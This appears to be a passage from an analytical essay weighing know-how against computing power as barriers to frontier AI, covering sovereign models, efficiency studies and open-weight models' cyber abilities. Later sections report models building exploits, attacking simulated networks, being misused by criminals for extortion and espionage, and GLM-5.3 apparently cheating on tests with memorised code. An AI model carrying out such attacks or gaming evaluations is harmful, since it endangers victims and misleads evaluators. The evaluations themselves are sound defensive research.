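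The projects to build models are more informative. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that, in the index's data to January 2026, 23 of the 40 such projects that disclosed their method adapted an existing open-weight model, most often Meta's Llama. Kazakhstan needed more help and built its national model with direct technical support from 01.AI, a Chinese developer. Adapting an existing model lets a country skip most of the work that requires experience, but it also saves chips and money, so the choice does not prove that the country could not have done that work itself.

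The number of projects training models from scratch more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to 21. CNAS judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

South Korea's A.X K1, from December 2025, is among the larger ones. A consortium led by SK Telecom, a phone company, trained it with government support, and the partners that CNAS lists are all Korean, including a games company, a chip designer and two universities. The model has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. With about 10 trillion tokens of training data, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

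6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a fiftieth of 10^26, the threshold above which a short-lived US rule from January 2025 would have controlled the most advanced closed models.

The consortium's project took about four months, including about 73 days for the main training run on 1,024 to 1,536 NVIDIA chips. Each chip therefore did between 200 and 310 trillion useful operations a second. The same calculation for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 gives about 200 trillion. The comparison is rough and favors the Korean team, which used a faster, less precise form of arithmetic. Even so, the consortium seems to have kept a large cluster reasonably busy, so it probably didn't trail the frontier for lack of basic competence at running one. Its choices of data and training methods are harder to judge because CNAS records no test scores for the model.

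Results are easier to see in the United Arab Emirates. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, so money constrains it less than almost any other state outside the two leaders. In September 2025, the Emirati company G42 and the Abu Dhabi university that later made K2-Horizon released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university trained the K2-Horizon flagship itself, using about as many operations as A.X K1 took. The flagship kept up with the open-weight models that its makers chose for comparison.

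A state that keeps up with the best open-weight models can still be behind the frontier. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which the best closed models achieved in about 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 never did, although it did better overall than every earlier open-weight model. This was a single test of one skill, and the evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

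A model well behind the frontier can also be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, which it does better than a version of Meta's Llama. Such a model is enough for a government that wants private translation, but not for one that wants to find software flaws before its enemies do.

Public evidence about states under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea and Iran, is too thin to show what holds them back. A failure there would be weak evidence, much weaker than a success, because sanctions cut off chips, money and contact with foreign engineers all at once. The Gillis describe a better-documented case from the Cold War. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet factories could not make them because their milling machines were not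 accurate enough.

### Separating know-how from chips and money

This record is not enough to establish that know-how holds most states back. Most of the lagging states are short of chips, money and experience together, so we cannot tell from their lag alone how much each shortage matters. CNAS's statement that only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital for competitive frontier models has the same problem. It is true, but it doesn't separate talent from the other requirements, since a country that lacked only chips would also be excluded.

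Cases in which a state lacks only one ingredient are more informative. Britain has plenty of research talent but few chips. Google DeepMind began in London, and Woodward and Rogoyski credit the country with deep strength in AI research. But Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain has no frontier laboratory of its own, which suggests that talented people are not enough. A defender of the know-how view could answer that DeepMind's experience belongs to an American parent company, so the British state cannot direct it. That is fair, but it means ownership is as much a barrier as knowledge.

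Meta, by contrast, had abundant computing power and data but appeared to struggle to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). This is probably the best evidence that know-how matters at the frontier separately from those resources, though outsiders can only guess how much of the trouble came from management. But the case fits poorly with the idea that know-how divides countries, because Meta is in California, near the kind of researchers it lacked, and the gap was between American companies.

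Two more cases come from weapons programmes. Japan was rich and technologically advanced in the 1980s and 1990s, and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter was still no better than the American F-16C on which it was based, and cost at least twice as much. The US Navy had trouble reproducing even a material for nuclear warheads that the United States had itself made in the 1980s, because few records remained and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. The Navy succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million.

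In both cases the state had money and an industrial base but lacked specific experience. Both ended with a working product that came late or cost too much, as one would expect if a lack of know-how delays states rather than stops them. But AI models become outdated so quickly that the same delay could keep a state from reaching the current frontier, which is the strongest reason to think know-how holds back all but two countries. For a state that would accept a fixed level of capability, the Korean and Emirati models suggest that money, chips and a few years of practice provide much of what it needs.

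### Whether middle powers could pool what they have

Few people who study these programmes expect a typical country to become self-sufficient. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues are more ambitious. They propose that middle powers, which they call bridge powers, build frontier models together, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

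Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries that share a model can split the cost. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and its cluster $20.6 billion, which they think is more than any one of these countries could sustain.

The proposal is somewhat plausible in terms of computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a standard NVIDIA chip, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. At 250 trillion operations a second each, roughly the rate of the Korean run, those 79,000 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which exceeds the 2025 American threshold. However, the chips are in many places and already have other users, and a frontier developer uses most of its computing power on experiments before the main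 run.

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. They think a well-funded project with an inspiring purpose could "call home" a large share of these people. The number is less encouraging than it looks because it includes any researcher who left Canada or France long ago and has no wish to return. Citations also measure influence on published research, and many of the engineers who keep a large training run going publish little.

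If the Gillis are right that know-how belongs to organisations, a project that recruited a hundred eminent researchers would not gain a laboratory's know-how. The recruits would still need to work together through several training runs before they functioned as a team. But AI teams are much smaller than the 6,000 engineers who worked on the F-35, so a project might hire a large part of an existing team.

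Politics could make it hard for states to pool their expertise. Tacit knowledge passes most easily between people who work side by side, but governments that share the cost of a project usually want some of the jobs in their own countries. Staff split among six countries would have trouble learning from the laboratory's mistakes. One main site would be better for training models, but parliaments would be less willing to fund it.

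A pooled project would test the know-how view better than any national programme has so far, because it could have enough chips and money. If it still fell well short of the frontier after several training runs, the most likely reasons would be missing know-how and the project's own politics.

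## The case that computing power does the excluding

Some analysts think that know-how spreads quickly, contrary to what the arguments so far assume, and that latecomers lack chips rather than expertise. Ideas spread from a laboratory through published papers, conversation and people who change jobs, and a rival who knows that something works can concentrate on reproducing it. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for o1, which is much more speculative, is 4 × 10^25.

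A team that learns how a rival trained its model may still need tens of thousands of chips to do the same. If computing power is the main barrier, a state or company with enough chips would soon learn to use them, and one without them would fall behind even with excellent engineers.

### Why cheaper training does not remove the leaders' advantage

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why the biggest spenders can stay ahead even though reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper every year. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

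The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls because chips do more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations. These improvements let more actors afford that level of performance (the access effect). They also give every actor, including those already ahead, a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

A simple version of the model makes performance depend on the product E × I, where I is an actor's spending on computing power and E is the efficiency of that spending. If E doubles, a given level of performance costs half as much. But a company that still spends I now gets what 2I used to buy. If it spends 100 times as much as a rival, it still has 100 times the rival's effective computing power. Large investors therefore reach each new capability before poorer actors do.

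The leaders lose this advantage when more performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on that task now gains almost nothing. But in algorithmic trading, even a tiny lead over competitors can be worth a great deal, so the richest developer may keep winning.

Pilz and colleagues assume that all actors have equal access to improvements in efficiency, so their model leaves out the know-how barrier. They acknowledge that large training runs require talented researchers, and that leading developers may keep their best methods to themselves. If an actor with budget I achieves only a fraction k of the best available efficiency E, its performance depends on k × E × I. A k of one tenth therefore lowers performance as much as cutting the budget to a tenth. Whether chips or know-how excludes more actors depends on whether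 the gap in budgets or the gap in efficiency is larger in practice.

### Measuring both gaps in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide the most direct measurement. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

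ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The terms are as follows.

- y is the model's share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing. The left side turns it into log-odds, which are 0 at a score of 50% and can rise without limit as the score approaches 100%.
- β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute, which they calculate with the rule C ≈ 6ND, and β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much of it.
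- δ_t depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and captures progress that all developers share.
- ν_j depends on the developer, and captures whatever lets one company regularly get more from the same compute. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

They estimate β_c at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. An effect of size x on the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/β_c). For example, shared progress between the first period and the last was 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. A developer in late 2024 could therefore match an early 2023 result with about 7.5 times less compute. The estimate of shared progress is slightly higher for the middle period than for the last, so progress was not steady.

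Mertens and colleagues use the equation to explain how the best score rose and how small models became good. The table gives each term's contribution in log-odds. The right-hand column compares the first model from a major developer to score at least 15% with the smallest one to do so later.

| Source of the change | Best model, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Efficient model, from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
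|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, computing power accounts for more than all of the improvement. It accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, hence the headline figure of 80 to 90%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than any gain from better methods. Among the efficient models, however, the compute needed for a 15% score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to offsetting the reduced compute.

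These frontier percentages concern two models. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14%, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Compute matters so much at the frontier because models there used enormous amounts of it.

The differences between developers look large. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as the comparison group of small developers, those outside the ten or so that the equation treats separately. Microsoft's advantage was about 60-fold and DeepSeek's only 2.3-fold. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly 10-fold and 9-fold, but they are so imprecise that the true advantage could be nil. The data are therefore weak evidence of how good these two frontier developers' know-how was.

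There was almost as much variation inside companies. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If the same staff and methods can produce such different results, a company's know-how does not guarantee a good model. But companies also train models for different purposes, and one built for coding may do poorly on a general test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on hard mathematics problems, the spread rose to 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had aimed at mathematics and others had not.

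The least reliable number in the analysis is the compute for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. If the true figure were a tenth of that and β_c stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the penalty for the individual model from 1.3 to 0.5, but compute would still be the main cause. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of these outside estimates, and compute again dominated at the frontier.

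### Whether laboratories with few chips can copy the leaders

A laboratory short of chips could still compete if it got more out of each one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers this possibility for companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as these two Chinese developers combined.

The central argument is that a more efficient method narrows the gap between two laboratories only if it helps the poorer one more. If both adopt a technique that halves the compute they need, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Copying saves the poorer laboratory the cost of research, but the richer one can copy too, especially when its rivals publish their methods and release their models. Researchers also move in both directions.

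Copying also takes time. Even if a laboratory understood a rival's method on the day of release, a new training run would take perhaps three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, the laboratory must also work out which parts of the method matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced most of their research.

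Epoch AI also doubts that poorer laboratories can invent better methods faster than the leaders, who can pay for more experiments and more researchers. It thinks poorer laboratories gain more from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and perhaps reduces the compute needed severalfold. It concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot keep up, though it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a surprise.

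Some techniques widen the gap between laboratories with more and less compute, even when everyone knows about them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements saved proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the model for each token might be 1.1 times as efficient as the older design at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory with little compute would gain little by copying it. It might even reject the design after a small trial because it lacked the compute for the larger trial that would show the benefit.

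### Turning a know-how gap into time

The same arithmetic can express a lack of know-how as a delay. Suppose a team has as many chips as the leaders, but its methods need k times as much computing power for the same result. If progress halves the required compute every h months, the team can match today's leading model after

T = h × log₂(k) months.

The 2024 estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023, puts h at eight months. At that rate, the delay for a team that needs ten times the compute is T = 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would shorten the delay to 12 × ln(10)/ln(6) ≈ 15 months. The table applies both rates to three gaps, two of them from estimates by Mertens and colleagues.

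| Extra compute needed | Delay if requirements halve every 8 months | Delay if requirements fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 15 months |
| 61 times | 47 months | 28 months |

All these figures assume that the team's computing requirements fall as fast as everyone else's. That is reasonable for a company whose engineers read the literature and study open models, but less so for a programme cut off by sanctions or secrecy. If the isolated team's methods improved half as fast, its 27 months would become 53, and if they didn't improve at all, it would need ten times as many chips.

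A team that doubled its computing power every year would cut the 27-month wait to about 16 months. Defenders of the compute view can therefore accept that know-how gaps exist and still think them secondary. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, compared with a 61-fold difference in efficiency.

Faster general progress also shortens the wait, but it does not bring the team closer to the frontier, because the leaders' methods improve just as fast.

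### What finished models leave out

Mertens and colleagues could study only models that developers finished and released. Their data omit teams whose training runs collapsed and teams that never started because they could not find anyone to lead the work. Suppose ten teams have similar clusters, five give up for lack of know-how, and the other five produce models of similar quality. An analysis of the five models would find no effect of know-how, although the lack of it had stopped half the teams. The data can therefore show how much know-how matters only among teams that have enough of it to finish.

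Many of the developers in the data had not trained a model from scratch. Most of the entries come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 770 models trace back to only 211 base models and the rest are adaptations. A small developer's low efficiency may therefore reflect a poor adaptation of Llama, and comparing that developer with Microsoft is weak evidence about who could manage a frontier training run.

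The developer effects also combine several advantages, only some of which are tacit. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, engineering skill and "teacher models", whose outputs a company uses to train smaller ones. A company with a strong teacher model may owe its efficiency to compute it used earlier. Minitron 4B, the efficient model in the table above, is probably an example. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. Its listed 10^21.4 operations correspond to only about 100 billion tokens, so that figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The 61-fold figure is therefore a poor measure of tacit skill.

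The measure of compute also partly reflects skill. The rule C ≈ 6ND counts the operations that went into the finished model, and that number depends on how well the team used its chips. Suppose two teams have identical clusters for the same three months. One runs its chips at 40% of their maximum speed and never restarts, while the other manages 20% and discards half its work because of a bug. The second team's model ends up with a quarter of the compute, and anyone using the equation would attribute its lower score to scale, when the cause was a lack of know-how.

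*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the same thing happening over time. Keeping chips busy gets harder as they become faster and clusters become larger, so a company may need a lot of new engineering just to use the same percentage of its chips' capacity as the year before. Outsiders record the bigger training run as growth in compute. A state that bought the same cluster would also need that engineering. Published training recipes supply some of it, but they rarely cover the largest clusters.

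If computing power were the only barrier, there should be more frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's computing power for AI. Much of the rest is in scattered data centres serving other customers, so nobody could simply redirect it to one training run. But Meta had plenty of chips when it went on a hiring spree for researchers, which is hard to explain if companies with enough chips acquire the expertise automatically.

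The leading companies think that some know-how has not spread. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This counts against the idea that methods leak almost as soon as someone invents them, although a company can overestimate the value of its secrets.

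### Anthropic's evidence on algorithmic progress

Some evidence from a frontier developer counts against the compute view. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models since 2023. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

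Much of the apparent contradiction with Mertens and colleagues comes from differences in what each study measured. The share of improvement that their method attributes to compute depends on how much compute grew. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 it grew about 5,000-fold, so it far outweighed the other factors. If a company keeps its training runs at roughly the same size for a year, any improvement has to come from other sources, even if extra compute would have helped as much as the equation predicts.

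Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. This omission affects the choice of GPT-4.5 as the best model of early 2025. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o1, which OpenAI had released earlier, scored 142.5. Before reinforcement learning, o1 predicted text about as well as the older GPT-4o, which scored 127. OpenAI had found a method that raised capability more than GPT-4.5's huge increase in scale did. The method uses extra compute in training and in answering, so the gain did not come from know-how alone. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten models, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

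The most important difference is between the compute for one training run and the compute for all the research behind it. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

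rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With these exponents, which are assumptions rather than measurements, a laboratory with a tenth of the research compute would progress about a third as fast. To keep pace, it would need 10^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 6.6 times as much research labour. A lack of chips would still keep most competitors from discovering frontier methods, even if a fairly modest cluster could apply those methods once somebody had found them.

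Some of the disagreement remains. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for such models. If those estimates were too high, some of the results their equation attributes to compute came from Anthropic's methods. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

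However, Anthropic has not published the compute for each model, and "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the most capable models may still depend on scale, much as Mertens and colleagues found.

Even 10^26 operations is a lot of computing for a newcomer. At the rate assumed earlier for one H100, such a run would need about 51,000 of these chips for 90 days. Almost no small group could pay for that, though the G7 countries other than the United States had just about enough chips in late 2025 to do it. If Kaplan is right, to make a model as good as Claude they would still have needed Anthropic's methods and the years of experiments that produced them.

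## The case that small groups can do without training expertise

A group that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to download a slightly weaker one, rent access to the best, or perhaps steal it. If a finished model does what the group wants, it hardly matters that the group doesn't know how to train one. Aum Shinrikyo had to make its own sarin, but a fraudster who wants ten thousand convincing letters can use a model that somebody else paid to train. People who take this view can accept that a lack of know-how and computing power keeps small groups from making frontier models, but they deny that this barrier does much to limit the harm such groups can do with AI.

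### Training, adapting and using a model

Training a model from scratch requires knowing how to run a cluster, choose data and interpret trial runs. Adapting a finished model, by continuing its training on new examples or tasks, avoids the main training run, with its restarts and expensive bugs, but still requires choosing data, scoring results and noticing when something has gone wrong. Using a model requires none of these skills. The user writes instructions, connects the model to other programs and checks its work, which many ordinary programmers can do.

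The costs differ even more than the skills. The table assumes a chip rents for $2 an hour, a round figure used only for comparison. It leaves out salaries and data, and the two training rows also leave out trial runs. The team sizes are Zhang's minimum for sustained frontier research and practitioners' estimates for repeating well-documented work. The price in the last row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. It is the estimated cost of one attempt by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, to break into a simulated company network.

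| Activity | Example | Chip-hours | Cost | Smallest likely team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the frontier | One run of 10^26 operations | 110 million | $220 million | 100 |
| Training a model well behind the frontier | Main run of South Korea's A.X K1 | 1.8 to 2.7 million | $4 million to $5 million | 2 or 3, plus post-training staff |
| Adapting a model for general use | Tülu 3 | 0.3 to 2.2 million | $0.6 million to $4 million | 2 to 4 |
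| Using a finished model | One simulated attack by GLM-5.2 | Included in the price | $46 | 1 |

The frontier run costs as much as nearly five million of the simulated attacks.

Adapting a model to one narrow job can cost far less than Tülu 3 did, but some adaptation is close to frontier work. Zhipu AI built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. The company attributed all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2 two months earlier, but the developer that improved it this much was an experienced one.

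A group that wants privacy must also find somewhere to run its copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at half a byte per parameter it needs at least 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting these at $2 an hour each would cost about $26,000 a month. A successful ransomware gang could easily pay that, but most lone offenders would have to use a hosting company, which might keep records or refuse them. A group that wanted to steal a closed model's weights would have to get past a leading developer's security, and would then need similar hardware to run the model.

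### What open-weight models can do

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One was ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on it, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash. With that included, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

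The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

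An attacker who can keep trying loses less from a low success rate than these numbers suggest. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, two attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success. If each has a 10% chance, it takes 22 attempts to reach 90%, which would cost about $1,000 at AISI's estimate of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2. Repeated attempts don't help with a step that the model cannot do at all, so Kimi K3's result of zero out of 41 was a more important limit than its result of one in ten.

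One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a path for the attacker. In a real company, the first few failures might alert the security staff.

Open-weight models soon went beyond Kimi K3's limits. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete working attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in presenting open-weight rivals as dangerous, but researchers at Epoch AI reached a similar result.

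*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive them. The model used these fixes to work out how to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, in under two days and for about $1,000 each.

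A beginner would need more than the $1,000. The Epoch AI team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without a successful attack. Using a model for difficult work evidently takes money and skill, although the skill is closer to ordinary software engineering than to training.

Some tests may also overstate what these models can do with unfamiliar software. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had found for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful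 runs they examined. Remembered code would help much less with a company's private software.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be about half a year. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.3. AISI and Barry used different tests, so their estimates do not show that the gap has widened again. The gap also varies by skill. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

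### What criminal groups have done

None of the well-documented criminal cases involves a group that trained a large model from scratch. This absence is fairly informative, because people who sell AI tools to criminals have a strong incentive to advertise a model of their own.

Products sold as criminal chatbots have mostly turned out to be other people's models under a new name. The seller of the original WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in 2023, said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products with the WormGPT name. One ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers added packaging, instructions and perhaps some adaptation.

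Until 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, most documented misuse of AI helped criminals with work they already did, such as writing phishing messages, translating, researching targets and developing malware. But in 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which its model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty targets. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's work because it sometimes invented results.

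In both cases the attackers used a closed model, so Anthropic could detect them and close their accounts. This biases the evidence, because developers can monitor the models they host but not private copies. Their threat reports would not include a gang that ran GLM-5.3 on its own chips. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private agents could greatly change organised cybercrime, because they can help with many tasks at once and let a few people supervise several stages of a break-in. This forecast is plausible, but it is not evidence that gangs already work this way.

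Lambert, the developer who worked on Tülu 3, has been more sceptical. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he argued that even an open release of Mythos would have accelerated existing cyber risks rather than transformed them. Then, in October, a wave of critical flaws in popular software came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if the attacker also gets people to visit the page.

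### Dependence on other people's releases

A group that cannot train models depends on the decisions of those who can. When Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave early access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). If developers stopped publishing weights, small groups would have only the models they had already downloaded. Rented access is even less dependable, because a developer can close an account and a government can shut off a whole service, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

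However, Zhang stresses that once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it, monitor its use or update its safeguards. Even if all releases stopped, small groups would keep the abilities they have now.

Small groups would struggle to go much further. Suppose releases stopped when open-weight models were six months behind the frontier. A year later, a group with the last open model would be 18 months behind, minus whatever it gained by adapting that model. GLM-5.3 shows that such gains can be large, but an experienced company made them. A criminal group could not count on doing the same, and would be even less likely to train a successor from scratch.

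This dependence means that the training barrier still affects small groups indirectly, by limiting how many developers could release a dangerous model. Suppose each capable developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of releasing such a model openly. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With fifty, it is over 99%. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but their number still matters. If training know-how spreads, or distillation makes it easier for new companies to catch up, small groups will have more potential suppliers.

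### The harms for which the lag matters

The lag matters most when an attacker competes with defenders who also use AI. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Suppose an organisation needs D months to find and fix the flaws that today's best model can discover, and open-weight models are L months behind. If D is greater than L, the organisation is exposed for

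D − L months.

A defender that needs a year to fix flaws would have been exposed for two to six months at the lags AISI measured in 2025, and for five to eight months at the more recent lags. A defender that needs three months would be safe in both cases. This assumes that the defender gets the best model immediately and that both sides' models find the same flaws.

The Firefox experiment shows how a defender's head start can help the attacker. A stronger model may find a flaw first, but once the fix is published, an attacker can use it to find the flaw with a weaker model. Users are then exposed until they receive the fix, even if the attacker's model is half a year behind. Many victims are even easier targets. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which attackers can exploit without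 the latest model.

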